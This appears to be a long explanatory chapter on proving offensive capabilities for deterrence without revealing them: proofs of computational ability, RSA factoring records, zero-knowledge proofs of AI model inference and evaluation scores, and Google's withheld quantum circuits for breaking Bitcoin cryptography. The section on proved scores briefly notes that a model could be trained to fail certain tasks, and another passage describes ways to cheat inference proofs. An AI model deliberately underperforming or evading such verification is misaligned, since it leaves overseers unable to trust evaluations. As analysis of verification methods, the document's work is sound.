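An attack that overloads a server may run for too long to prove directly. In Galois' *Introducing Cheesecloth*, the engineer James Parker estimates that one such attack runs for 10 trillion cycles and says that a direct proof could take tens or even hundreds of years. His team was working on using symbols to stand for whole ranges of values, so that the circuit does not have to repeat every cycle.

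Other attacks exploit race conditions, in which two parts of a program interfere with each other because of the timing of their operations. Cheesecloth does not support programs whose parts use memory simultaneously. A prover could in principle include the order of events in its witness, but the proof would then show only that some order makes the attack work, not that the attacker can bring that order about. The lone prover's proof for Vladivostok has a similar limitation.

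Networks make the model larger. For Heartbleed, Cuéllar and colleagues recorded the malicious request in advance and had the simulated server read it from secret memory, which was enough because the attack needed only one server and one message. An intrusion that moves through several machines would require a model of each machine, the traffic between them and any defences on the way. Even a common goal like gaining administrator rights on a single computer requires a model of an operating system with different users, which Green and colleagues left for later work.

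Many intrusions begin when an employee opens an attachment or gives a password to a stranger, and no set of equations determines whether the employee will do so. A prover could establish that the attachment would take over the computer once opened, but whether anyone would open it would remain a matter of judgement.

Green and colleagues warn that a badly chosen statement can produce a valid but meaningless proof. In the power grid case, even a proof of a well-chosen statement could be taken to show more than it does. A state could prove that certain bytes will make a certain version of the control software open the circuit breakers. It could not prove in the same way that the bytes will reach the controller, or that engineers will be unable to close the breakers by hand. The rival would have to judge these points from its own knowledge of its network, which may be better than the attacker's.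 The rival would at least know whether it was running that version of the software.

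## How can one prove an ability rather than a single secret?

An exploit proof covers one flaw in one version of a program. If the rival replaces the control software of its power grid, the proof remains valid but the threat is gone. A general ability would make a more durable deterrent. For example, a state that could factor any number of the size the rival uses for encryption could keep reading the rival's messages no matter how often the rival changed its keys.

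Proving knowledge of a single secret does not prove a general ability. A state that proves it knows the factors of one 600-digit number may have stolen them, or may have made the number itself by multiplying two primes. To show that it can factor such numbers in general, it needs a proof of ability, which shows that the prover can solve a whole class of problems.

### Testing a power by sampling

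In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Computational Power*, Yung (1990) imagined that the National Security Agency, which breaks codes for the American government, had announced an efficient way to factor large numbers. Cryptographers would demand to see the algorithm, and the agency would refuse because the algorithm would be top secret.

The agency could write a formal proof that its algorithm is correct and fast, then use a method devised by the cryptographer Manuel Blum to show in zero-knowledge that it has such a proof. But the agency needs the algorithm to do this. Yung also wanted to cover a prover with only input-output access, which can feed numbers into a machine and read off the factors but cannot see how the machine finds them. A government would be in this position if an ally had lent it a sealed device.

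Yung treats the prover's claim as a hypothesis for a statistical test. There are too many numbers of a given length to ask for the factors of each, so the verifier takes a sample. It multiplies two random primes of equal length, sends the product and asks for the factors, then repeats this with new primes. The test assumes that factoring is hard enough on average that a prover with no special power would fail on at least half of the products. Such a prover has less than one chance in a million of factoring 20 in a row. A verifier that wants to allow for occasional failures can send 100 numbers and require 75 correct answers. The same prover would pass that test at most about once in 3.5 million attempts.

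The method suits problems that are hard on average and that the verifier can generate at random together with a solution. Computing discrete logarithms qualifies, and so does decrypting RSA, an encryption system that is secure only if factoring is hard. Finding software flaws is a worse fit because the verifier would need many programs that resemble the rival's real software, each with a flaw the verifier already knows. The verifier could plant the flaws, but a prover that finds planted flaws may be worse at finding the ones programmers leave by accident.

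Yung had two uses in mind. Someone who had broken an encryption system could convince its users to replace it without teaching criminals how to attack it. The seller of a decryption machine could let a customer test it without letting the customer use the test to decrypt real messages. A state that wanted to deter a rival would not welcome the first use, because the rival might replace its encryption too.

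### What counts as having an ability

Yung's definition applies only to problems assumed to be hard. *Proving Computational Ability* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992; formally published in 2011) drops this condition. Its definition starts from a relation and a distribution. The relation is the set of all pairs of a problem and a correct solution, and the distribution sets how likely the verifier is to pick each problem. For factoring, one pair is the number 77 with the solution 7 and 11, and the verifier might pick problems by multiplying two random 300-digit primes.

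The definition then uses an extractor, like the one that shows what a prover knows in Schnorr's protocol. The extractor must solve problems drawn from the distribution, using the prover as a subroutine. If it succeeds, the ability must have come from the prover.

A verifier's test certifies the ability with error κ if it meets two conditions. Some prover has to be able to pass it every time. And for any prover that passes with a probability p greater than κ, the extractor has to find a solution in an expected number of steps no greater than

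nᶜ / (p − κ)

where n is the length of the input that both parties start with, such as a public key, and c is a constant. The error κ allows for provers that pass by luck. If κ is zero and the prover always passes, the extractor needs at most nᶜ steps. If the prover passes only one time in a hundred, the extractor may take a hundred times as long.

The weaker version of the definition requires the extractor to solve any one of a series of problems, while the stronger version requires it to solve the single problem it is given. A state that can decrypt one in ten of its rival's messages has the weaker ability but not the stronger.

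The simplest test, in which the verifier sends one random problem and checks the answer, certifies only the weaker kind. Bellare and Goldreich also analyse a test in which the prover must solve all of 2n problems sent at once, each n bits long. They show that a prover that passes can be used to solve at least one problem in a fresh random list of the same length.

A proof of knowledge is the special case in which the distribution contains only one problem. An exploit proof is like an exam with one question that the prover has seen in advance.

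Nothing in the definition requires zero-knowledge. Plain questions and answers are enough to demonstrate an ability, but the answers themselves may help the verifier.

### When an answer gives away the secret

The square-root test for someone who claims to know a number's factors can reveal those factors to the verifier, who then gains the ability being tested. Suppose the prover knows that 77 is 7 times 11. The verifier picks 10 and sends its square, which is 23 modulo 77. The square roots of 23 modulo 77 are 10, 32, 45 and 67, and the prover returns 45. The verifier subtracts 10 from 45 to get 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77, and can now use the factors to take square roots modulo 77.

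Other leaks need many more answers. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* describes an attack that researchers at UC San Diego and the French institute Inria developed against devices that apply a private RSA key to any number they receive. After enough queries, the attacker can forge signatures without the device and without factoring the key. Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) reports that the attack on a 1024-bit key took the equivalent of 1,380 years on one processor core, whereas factoring the key would take at least 500,000. A test of a few dozen questions is safe from this attack, which needs billions of queries or more, but a customer with unlimited free trials of Yung's decryption machine might no longer need to buy it.

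A verifier can also cheat by asking a question whose answer it does not know. For example, it could send an intercepted message and get the prover to decrypt it.

One repair is to have the verifier prove, before the prover replies, that it already knows an answer. This stops the verifier from sending messages it has intercepted. If the problem has only one answer, the prover can then safely send it. But a square-root problem has more than one answer, so the verifier that knew the root 10 still learned something when the prover sent 45.

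The other repair is for the prover to show in zero-knowledge that it has a root, without sending the root. This is not enough on its own either. Tompa explains that a dishonest verifier would learn that the number it sent is a perfect square, which it may have been unable to work out itself. Tompa's final protocol therefore uses both repairs.

Both parties can use the same short proof by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff. Here the prover shows that it knows a square root of 23, namely 45.

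1. The prover picks a random number, say 3, and sends its square, 9.
2. The verifier tosses a coin. It asks either for a root of 9 or for a root of 23·9 = 207, which is 53 modulo 77.
3. In the first case the prover sends 3. In the second it sends 45·3 = 135, which is 58 modulo 77.
4. The verifier squares the answer and compares. The square of 58 is 3,364, which is indeed 53 modulo 77.

A prover that could answer both questions could divide 58 by 3, modulo 77, and get the root 45. So a prover that doesn't know a root fails at least half the time in each round, and its chance of passing ten rounds is less than one in a thousand. The 58 does not reveal which root the prover has. If the prover had started with the root 10 and the random number 52, it would have sent the same 9 and the same 58, so no amount of computing power could distinguish the two cases.

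In a proof of ability, the prover may be unusually good at breaking codes. In Yung's full protocol, the verifier sends a product of two primes and proves that it knows the factors, and then the prover proves that it knows them too. If the verifier's proof relied on encryption to hide the factors, the prover might break the encryption and copy the answer. Yung therefore requires the verifier's proof to hide the factors perfectly, however powerful the prover is.

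Tests of quantum computers have a similar weakness. In a proof of quantumness, as *Quantum Advantage has Few Complexity Implications* (2026) defines it, a quantum prover almost always convinces an ordinary computer, while an efficient prover without a quantum computer has only a negligible chance of doing so. But *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Quantumness* (2026) points out that a dishonest verifier could use the quantum prover to solve hard problems. Adding an ordinary zero-knowledge proof fixes some existing tests.

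### Sealing the answer

Yung's protocol is slow because each of its many rounds contains complete zero-knowledge proofs. Okamoto, Chaum and Ohta's *Direct Zero Knowledge Proofs of Computational Power in Five Rounds* gives a protocol that uses commitments instead and takes five messages. In the following example, the prover claims that it can decrypt anything encrypted with a particular RSA key.

1. The prover picks a random string r and sends a commitment to it.
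2. The verifier picks a random text, encrypts it and sends the result.
3. The prover decrypts it and sends a commitment to the text. Hiding the text takes a second random string, s. The prover also sends u, which has a 1 wherever r and s differ and a 0 wherever they agree.
4. The verifier sends the original text.
5. The prover compares this with its own answer. If they match, it opens the commitment to r. If they do not, it stops.

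The verifier now combines r and u to recover s. If r is 1010 and s is 0110, then u is 1100, and putting a 1 wherever u and r differ and a 0 elsewhere gives back 0110. With s, the verifier can check that the commitment from step 3 contained the text.

The prover could not have copied the text, because it committed to its answer before the verifier sent the text. A verifier that sent an intercepted message has no text to send in step 4, so it cannot open the prover's commitment.

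The extractor needs r, so the protocol can't simply leave it out and have the prover reveal s at the end. The extractor plays one round honestly to obtain r, rewinds the prover to the moment after its first message, and sends an encrypted text that the extractor cannot decrypt. The prover replies with u and a commitment to the answer. The extractor uses r to calculate s, then recovers the committed text one bit at a time by checking whether a 0 or a 1 fits. Okamoto and colleagues use this extractor to show that a prover that passes can decrypt.

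If a problem has several answers, the prover commits to each one separately and opens only the one the verifier names. For the square roots of 23 modulo 77, the prover commits to 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the verifier sends 10, the prover opens that commitment and keeps the others closed, so the verifier does not get the second root it needs to factor 77. The protocol works only if there are few enough answers to list.

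The two parties repeat the exchange with new problems to make cheating less likely. They can run all the repetitions in parallel, so the whole proof still takes five messages.

### What the verifier can conclude

A passed test gives an estimate of how often the prover succeeds, and its precision depends on the sample size. Twenty correct answers in a row make a success rate of 50% very unlikely, but a prover that succeeds 95% of the time would still have a 36% chance of getting all twenty right. This uncertainty hardly matters for deterrence, since few governments would feel secure if 95% of their messages could be read.

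The choice of distribution matters more. A prover that has stolen a private key can decrypt any number of random texts encrypted with that key, but it will fail if the verifier makes new keys for the test. The verifier could end the threat from a stolen key by replacing that key, whereas a prover that can break new keys forces it to change its whole encryption system. The verifier should therefore test both existing and new keys. The new keys should be of the kind its own equipment produces, because the prover might have found a weakness in one manufacturer's random-number generator.

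The test does not show how the prover found the answers. Bellare and Goldreich note that the ability to invert a normally hard-to-invert function could come from a secret key or from enormous computing power. A new algorithm could also provide it. A proof of quantumness reveals a little more, because it rules out ordinary computers, but it does not show how the quantum computer works.

The prover could also pass the questions to a helper. The extractor treats the prover and everything it consults as one machine, so the definition does not distinguish a state that owns a codebreaking device from one that calls an ally who owns one. The rival would care about the difference because the ally might refuse to help in a war.

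Stored answers are a smaller problem. There are far too many 600-digit products of two primes for anyone to store all their factors. But the verifier has to keep its answers secret until the prover has committed to its own. A prover that had broken into the verifier's computer could read the answers and pass without the ability it claimed, though the break-in would itself show an alarming capability.

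If speed is part of the claim, the verifier can set a time limit, but this doesn't account for the time the prover spent preparing. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind improved a method of factoring many keys of the same length together, which spreads the cost of the heaviest calculations across the keys. Each additional 1024-bit key costs on average a thirtieth as much as it did with earlier techniques. A prover that had done this shared work beforehand could answer quickly, and the rival might wrongly conclude that the prover could attack keys of any length at the same speed.

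### Solving a puzzle in public

Like any live exchange, the five-message protocol convinces only the verifier that takes part in it. Others can be persuaded only if the problems come from a source that neither party controls. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Computational Power in the Shared String Model* (De Santis, Okamoto and Persiano, 1994) studies the case in which both parties start with the same random string. But the simplest way to demonstrate an ability is to publish the answer to a famous unsolved problem, which requires no protocol.

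RSA Security, the company founded by the inventors of RSA, published a list of such problems in 1991. Each is a large number made by multiplying two secret primes. In early September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X and wrote that it divided RSA-260, a 260-digit number from the list. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explained that anyone could check this by doing the division.

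Lu gave almost no details at first, beyond saying he had used paper and pencil. Scientific American guessed that he had tried random primes until one worked, which could not have succeeded because there are more than 10¹²⁷ primes of the right length. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu published his method six days after finding the factors. Until then, anyone could see that he had the factors but could not tell from them how he had found them. He had run a known algorithm, the number field sieve, on graphics processors, and AI agents had helped him speed up the software. The calculation took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000.

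Even so, experts had little reason to suspect a secret algorithm. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) reported that the previous record took about 2,700 years of processor time, using openly available software. One member of the team behind that record told Scientific American that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much work, which a well-funded company could afford. Later that month, Anthropic engineer Steve Weis factored RSA-896, which is 34 bits longer than RSA-260, with help from Claude and up to 2,048 graphics chips, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026).

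The factors of RSA-2048, the largest number on the list, would be much stronger evidence. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that factoring a number of that size would take about ten billion times as much effort as RSA-260, or about four quadrillion dollars at Lu's prices. Nobody could afford that, so the world would conclude that the prover had a new algorithm or a powerful quantum computer, unless somebody had kept a copy of the primes.

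It also matters who chose the number. When researchers factored RSA-768, Scientific American's *record 232 digit number from cryptography challenge factored* noted that others had already factored larger numbers, but these were special cases that were easier to factor. A prover that chooses its own number can cheat more simply by multiplying two primes and announcing them as the factors. Even with a number from the list, the prover has solved only one problem, and a method that cost $414,000 for RSA-260 would cost about as much again for the next number of that size.

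In November 2026, rumours spread that an AI lab had found a fast way to factor large numbers. Free Press Journal's *'Not An Anthropic Group'* reported that no public information supported the rumours. The situation closely resembled Yung's imaginary dispute. A lab with such a method could have settled the matter by posting one factor of RSA-2048, but by the end of the month no lab had claimed to have such a method.

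## Can the capability of a whole AI model be proved?

A company or state that has trained a powerful AI model might want to show a rival how capable the model is without handing it over. It could ask the rival for hard problems and send back solutions, as in a test of codebreaking. But correct solutions would not show that the model had found them, because a team of experts might have written them. The difference matters to the rival because a model's owner can run thousands of copies of it at once, while a team of experts can't be copied.

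Inference means running a trained model, and provable inference is a way to show that a particular model produced a particular output. The prover publishes a commitment to the model's weights (the billions of numbers set by training), runs the model on a prompt and attaches a proof to the reply. The statement consists of the commitment, the architecture (the arrangement of the model's layers), the prompt and the reply. The witness consists of the weights and the intermediate numbers in the calculation.

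Researchers developed the technique mainly for customers, who cannot tell from a reply whether the provider ran the advertised model or a cheaper one. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, also mentions auditors, who need to know whether the model in use is the one that outside evaluators tested.

### Whole numbers only

Ordinary AI software uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. As a result, a sum can depend on the order of the additions. A computer that keeps three digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds 0.4 again, because it rounds 100.4 down both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. GPUs, the processors that run most AI models, order their additions differently depending on the software and on how many requests they are handling. A tiny difference can change one token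 (a word or part of a word), which affects everything the model writes afterwards.

A proof needs a calculation with exactly one correct result. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system from MoonMath.ai, therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only integers and follows a fixed rule for every rounding. This makes the model slightly worse. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese model with public weights, gives the same most likely next token as the original in 86.3% of cases. Integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored at most 1.6 percentage points lower on a test of general knowledge and at most 1.7 points lower on school mathematics problems.

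The mismatch is a serious problem for a customer. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that the integer model is not the one the provider runs, so an honest provider may be unable to prove a reply it has already sent. Song instead leaves the provider's floating-point software unchanged and checks random samples of its calculations, allowing for rounding errors. By default, though, a provider can get just under half of the calculation wrong and still pass.

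A prover that wants to demonstrate a capability does not have this problem, because it can use the integer version. If that version can find flaws in a rival's software, the rival has reason to worry, even if the original model would have used different words.

### Multiplying by secret weights

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights and adds up the products. Sable and several other systems prove that these sums are correct using the sumcheck protocol, a method from the early 1990s.

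A toy layer has two inputs, 2 and 4, and two weights, 3 and 5. Its output is 3·2 + 5·4 = 26. The prover wants to convince the verifier that 26 is correct without going through every multiplication.

1. Both parties treat each pair of numbers as two points on a line. The weights lie on W(t) = 3 + 2t, which is 3 when t = 0 and 5 when t = 1. The inputs lie on X(t) = 2 + 2t. The prover knows both lines, and the verifier knows neither.
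2. The prover multiplies the lines and sends the result, g(t) = 6 + 10t + 4t².
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 20 = 26.
4. The verifier picks a random t, say 7, and calculates g(7) = 272.
5. The prover replies that W(7) = 17 and X(7) = 16, and the verifier checks that 17·16 = 272.

A prover that claimed an output of 27 would have to send a different g in step 2. Two different quadratics agree for at most two values of t, and Sable draws t from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so the false g would almost certainly give the wrong value in step 4.

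The verifier still has to check that 17 and 16 are right. The commitment to the weights lets the prover show that 17 lies on the line through them. The 16 depends on the layer's inputs, which are the previous layer's outputs, so the verifier checks it by repeating the procedure on that layer. The checks continue backwards through the model until they reach the prompt, which the verifier knows.

Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 products needs 12 rounds. The verifier can check a whole matrix at once by combining all the entries using random multipliers and checking the single sum that results.

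This simple form of the method is not zero-knowledge, because anyone who learns that W(7) = 17 has one equation about the secret weights, and enough equations would reveal them all. Solberg estimates that this would take about 19,000 proofs and recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public. A system for secret models has to mask such values with random numbers.

### Rounding and curved functions

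The rest of the calculation uses operations other than sums and products. After each multiplication, the model has to shrink the result, or the numbers would keep growing. Suppose it divides 26 by 8 and rounds to the nearest integer, 3. The prover shows that 26 + 4 = 8·3 + 6 and that the remainder, 6, lies between 0 and 7. Without the limit on the remainder, a prover could claim that the answer was 2, with a remainder of 14.

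Other steps use curved functions such as the exponential, which are awkward to write as equations. With integers, the number of possible inputs is limited, so the two parties can agree on a public table that lists the rounded output for each one. The prover then has to show that each input-output pair it used appears in the table.

A random number first merges each input and its output into one value. Suppose the table then contains 4, 9 and 16, and the model used 9, 4 and 9. The prover commits to how often it used each entry, and the proof establishes, for a random x, that

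1/(x − 9) + 1/(x − 4) + 1/(x − 9) = 1/(x − 4) + 2/(x − 9) + 0/(x − 16)

The left side has one fraction for each use, and the right side has one for each line of the table. If the prover had used a false value, 10, the left side would contain 1/(x − 10), which no fraction on the right could match.

Modular arithmetic gives these systems one loophole, because a false value used exactly as many times as the modulus would count as zero uses. Sable's modulus is about two billion, but a run of 16,384 tokens needs some 700 billion lookups. Sable therefore divides the lookups into groups smaller than the modulus and checks each group separately.

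### FlashProve

Anthropic published FlashProve, an open-source research prototype, on 2 November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the company's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on an integer version of Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with public weights. The model has about 400 billion weights, but it is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models.

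The prover first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. Every verifier downloads the resulting 6.5-megabyte commitment file once. After about 16 million requests, the prover has to make a new commitment to keep the weights hidden.

Each request can have up to 1,024 tokens, and its proof is 18.78 megabytes. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, and needs no GPU. A rival could check one on a laptop without contacting the prover, which makes FlashProve much better suited to deterrence than the day-long interactive proofs of software flaws.

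On one H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, the prover handles about 110 tokens per second, counting both prompt and output tokens. This figure applies to batches of 24 requests, so a full batch of 1,024-token requests takes nearly four minutes. A single request of that length takes 58.8 seconds, according to *Maverick* (2026), a paper about a different verification system that shares its name with Meta's model.

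By default, a proof covers only the token that follows the text in the request. Another setting covers every token of a finished reply, but it also accepts some tokens that were not the model's first choice. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers found no measurable difference in speed. Ticong also notes that none of 192 replies written by ordinary floating-point software matched the integer model's first choice at every position.

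Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with vLLM, a widely used program for running models. At the heaviest load tested, the ratio was about 94. Both ratios compare proving with reading a prompt, which a model does faster than writing, so the ratio for a written reply is probably smaller.

Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. This verifier is slow, so everyday checking relies on a faster one in C++. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but no formal proof covers the C++ verifier or the prover.

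According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture, and the time needed to make a proof might leak information about the weights. A developer with a secret model could guard against the timing leak by releasing every proof after the same fixed delay, but it would still have to reveal how the model's layers are arranged, which may be among its most valuable secrets.

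### How proving became affordable

In 2024, proofs for large models were far too slow for a test of any size. The zkLLM system, released that year, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, according to *DiFR* (2025). Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, reduced the time for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to less than 25 seconds. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) note in *DeepProve* that zkGPT covered only a single token, while their system covers every token the model generates.

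*NANOZK*, an ICLR 2026 paper, proves each layer separately so that many computers can share the work. A March version, *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), links the layers with a chain of hashes and reports a total proof size of about 83 kilobytes for a 12-layer model. A verifier can save time by checking only some layers, but then loses the full guarantee.

| System | Date | Model | Proving speed | Time to check |
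|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2024 | 13 billion weights | 803 s per pass | – |
| zkGPT | June 2025 | GPT-2 | Under 25 s for one token | – |
| NANOZK | 2026 | Similar in size to GPT-2 | 43 s | 0.023 s |
| DeepProve | May 2026 | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | 174 and 86 tokens per minute | 1 to 3.7 s |
| VerInf | By November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | – |
| FlashProve | November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick | 110 tokens per second | 17 to 21 s |
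| Sable (not zero-knowledge) | November 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 s | 19 s |

These systems ran on different hardware and proved different things, so most of the rows can be compared only roughly. The most useful comparison is between VerInf and FlashProve, because both proved the same model. The VerInf figure, which Infobae takes from Anthropic's report, works out to 51 seconds per token, so FlashProve is more than 5,000 times as fast. The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on another model but has not published its code. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable's system accepts up to about 16,000 tokens.

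### From one reply to a score

A proof that a model wrote one good reply is weak evidence of ability, since the prover may have chosen its best example. A proved score on a whole set of tasks is stronger evidence. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. They committed to a model's weights, ran the model on a set of test questions, proved that it produced each answer, and combined the results into a score. Their models were tiny by current standards. One recognized handwritten digits, and another was a language model that attempted a sample of programming problems.

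A proved score shows that the prover has weights that achieve it. The score is only a minimum for what the prover can do, because the prover chooses which model to test. It may have a stronger, undisclosed model, or it may have trained the tested model to fail at certain tasks. A better prompt might also have produced a higher score. No number of proofs can show that the prover has nothing stronger.

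A proved score gives a lower bound on a model's capability, which is what deterrence needs, because the prover wants the rival to believe that the threat is at least that large. A proved score cannot provide the upper bound that a treaty limiting the abilities of AI models would need.

The floor also applies only to tasks like those in the test. If a model solves 300 of 500 randomly chosen tasks, the verifier can be about 95% confident that it would solve at least 56% of all tasks of that kind. But if the tasks involved web servers, the verifier would learn little about the model's skill with power station controllers.

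The verifier also should not draw conclusions from the model's advertised size. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a valid proof ties an output to the committed weights but does not guarantee that the model does as much computation as its declared size suggests. This does not affect the score, because a small model that solves 300 tasks is as good at them as a large one that solves the same ones.

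### Fresh tasks and hidden answers

If the prover knows the tasks in advance, the score means very little. A model with billions of weights can easily memorize 500 answers, and the proof would still be valid because the answers came from the committed weights. The prover therefore has to publish its commitment first, and only then should the verifier send tasks that nobody has published before.

The verifier also has to control everything else that goes into the model. If the prover can add secret instructions to the prompt, it can wait for the tasks, have experts solve them and put the solutions in the instructions. Song's design allows hidden instructions but includes them in the commitment, so the prover cannot change them later. Many models also pick each token partly at random, and a prover that controlled the random numbers could rerun a task until the model succeeded. FlashProve's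 default setting avoids this by accepting only the most likely token. Sable allows random choices but derives them from a number that the client supplies.

Even a fair test may reveal what the prover wants to protect. In FlashProve, the verifier sees both the prompt and the reply. That is harmless if the task is to prove a theorem, but if the task is to find a flaw in the rival's power-grid software, the reply describes the flaw and the rival can repair it. The model's reasoning may reveal even more, because it could teach the rival how to find other flaws.

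South and colleagues describe one solution, which is to prove only the score and keep the answers secret. A further proof takes the individual answers as secret input, compares them with the correct ones and reveals only the total. This also hides which tasks the model solved, and so where it is weak.

For software flaws, there is no list of correct answers to compare with, so the prover would have to add an exploit proof to every task to show that each secret answer works. On Galois's figures from March 2024, 500 of these proofs would take about 13 hours if every target were as simple as GRIT, but more than five months if every target were as complex as OpenSSL. Each exploit proof would also have to use the same commitment to the answer as the inference proof, so that the prover could not substitute an exploit from somewhere else. None of the inference systems described here combines the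 two kinds of proof in this way.

### The price of a serious test

Hard tasks can take a lot of reasoning. If each of 500 tasks needs 100,000 tokens, the proof has to cover 50 million tokens. At FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens per second, that would take about 455,000 seconds, or 5.3 days, on one GPU. With 100 GPUs, it would take about 76 minutes. Any organization able to train a powerful model could easily afford this.

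However, FlashProve cannot run such a test because it is limited to 1,024 tokens. Splitting each task into 98 pieces would not help, because a proof for one piece shows only what the model would output given the tokens in that piece. When the model solved the task, its output also depended on all the earlier tokens.

Longer requests also take longer to prove per token. In a step called attention, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. Sable proved 16,384 tokens in 253 seconds when they were split into four separate texts, and in 398 seconds when they formed one. If attention accounts for the difference, a single text of 100,000 tokens would take about 2.3 hours, and 500 of them would take about seven weeks on one GPU.

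A state could easily afford even seven weeks of GPU time, so memory is the more immediate obstacle. Sable already used 72 of its GPU's 96 gigabytes for 16,384 tokens, without the extra work of hiding the weights. A proof of 100,000 tokens would need a way to divide the calculation among several GPUs or keep more of it in slower memory. These systems became much faster between 2024 and 2026, so the present limit may not last long.

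### Beyond the model

When an AI system carries out an attack, it issues a command, another program executes the command, and the result becomes part of the model's next prompt. A proof of inference takes that result as given. The prover could invent a message saying that a password had worked, and the proof would correctly show how the model responded to it. Song states that FlashProve-Next does not guarantee that such outside information is true.

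If the tools are ordinary programs with predictable results, the prover could run them in a zkVM and prove their output too. The test would then take place in a simulated network, and the rival would have to judge how closely it resembled the real one. Alternatively, the rival could run the test network itself to be sure the results were genuine. But then it would see every command the model sent and could learn the method the proof was meant to hide.

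Like an exploit proof, a proved score does not show that the prover can reach the rival's controllers. If the prover has stolen a password that gives it access, it could prove this separately by showing in zero-knowledge that it knows a password matching a hash in the rival's records. But the rival would probably then change all its passwords.

The proof does not reveal how much computing power the prover has either. According to Song, such a proof shows that the prover has a valid record of the calculation, but not which GPU performed it. A group with one rented GPU could therefore get the same score as a state that can run 100,000 copies of the model, although the state would be far more dangerous. Chips that sign a record of what they run could provide some evidence of the hardware. Physical reach is even harder to prove, because no calculation can show that the prover has drones within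 range of a substation or an agent working inside it.

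## What happened when Google proved an attack and withheld it?

Unlike Galois and Trail of Bits, Google had a real secret to protect. On 30 March 2026, its quantum computing group and co-authors from Berkeley, Stanford and the Ethereum Foundation submitted *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman et al., 2026). The paper reports a way to break the cryptography behind Bitcoin with far fewer quantum computing resources than earlier methods. It gives a zero-knowledge proof that the team had the method, but does not disclose the method itself.

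Google wanted to warn the owners of vulnerable systems so that they would replace their cryptography. A state that meant to use the attack as a deterrent would not want them to do so. But both Google and such a state would have to convince outsiders that the attack exists without teaching them how to carry it out.

### The claim

The owner of a Bitcoin account has a private key, which is a secret number k, and a public key, which is a point on a curve called secp256k1. Two points on the curve can be added to get a third, and adding k copies of a fixed starting point gives the public key. Finding k from the public key is a version of the discrete logarithm problem, whose difficulty also protects the secret in Schnorr's protocol. A large enough quantum computer could solve it with Shor's 1994 algorithm.

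The size of the computer needed depends on the circuit, the sequence of elementary operations (gates) it runs. The two most important numbers are how many logical qubits the circuit uses and how many Toffoli gates. A logical qubit is a reliable quantum bit made from hundreds of unreliable physical ones. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, and these gates account for most of the running time.

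For example, a circuit can add 1 to a three-bit number in three operations. It flips the left bit if the other two are both 1, flips the middle bit if the right one is 1, and then flips the right bit. This turns 011 into 111, then 101, then 100, so 3 becomes 4. The circuit uses three qubits. It uses one Toffoli gate, because only the first operation depends on two other bits.

Google claimed to have two circuits for the whole attack. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The fastest published design, from 2023, needed about 200 million Toffoli gates and over 2,000 qubits. Another design needed only 1,100 qubits but more than 100 billion gates.

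Babbush and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run either circuit in 18 to 23 minutes. Half of the calculation doesn't depend on the victim's public key, so an attacker could do that half in advance and finish 9 to 12 minutes after seeing the key. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a payment, so the attacker could see a pending payment, work out the payer's private key and send a forged payment in its place.

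Nobody has a machine anywhere near that size. The record in July 2026 was just under 100 logical qubits, according to Bischoff's Scientific American article *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs*.

### Why Google withheld the circuits

Google's researchers had published their earlier circuits in full, including those for breaking RSA. Craig Gidney, who designed the new ones, had meant to do the same. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, recalls finding the improvement about a year earlier and facing objections to publication for the first time. Gidney put the chance that a code-breaking quantum computer would exist within years at between 10% and 50%. In that case, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their cryptography in time, and a published circuit might help attackers more than defenders. The proof was a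 compromise, and Gidney admits to having been easy to persuade.

Saying nothing also had risks. Babbush and colleagues feared that people who overestimated how hard an attack would be would delay moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. But publishing a frightening estimate without evidence could do harm too. A cryptocurrency has value only while people trust it, so an unsupported claim that somebody can break it may itself amount to an attack.

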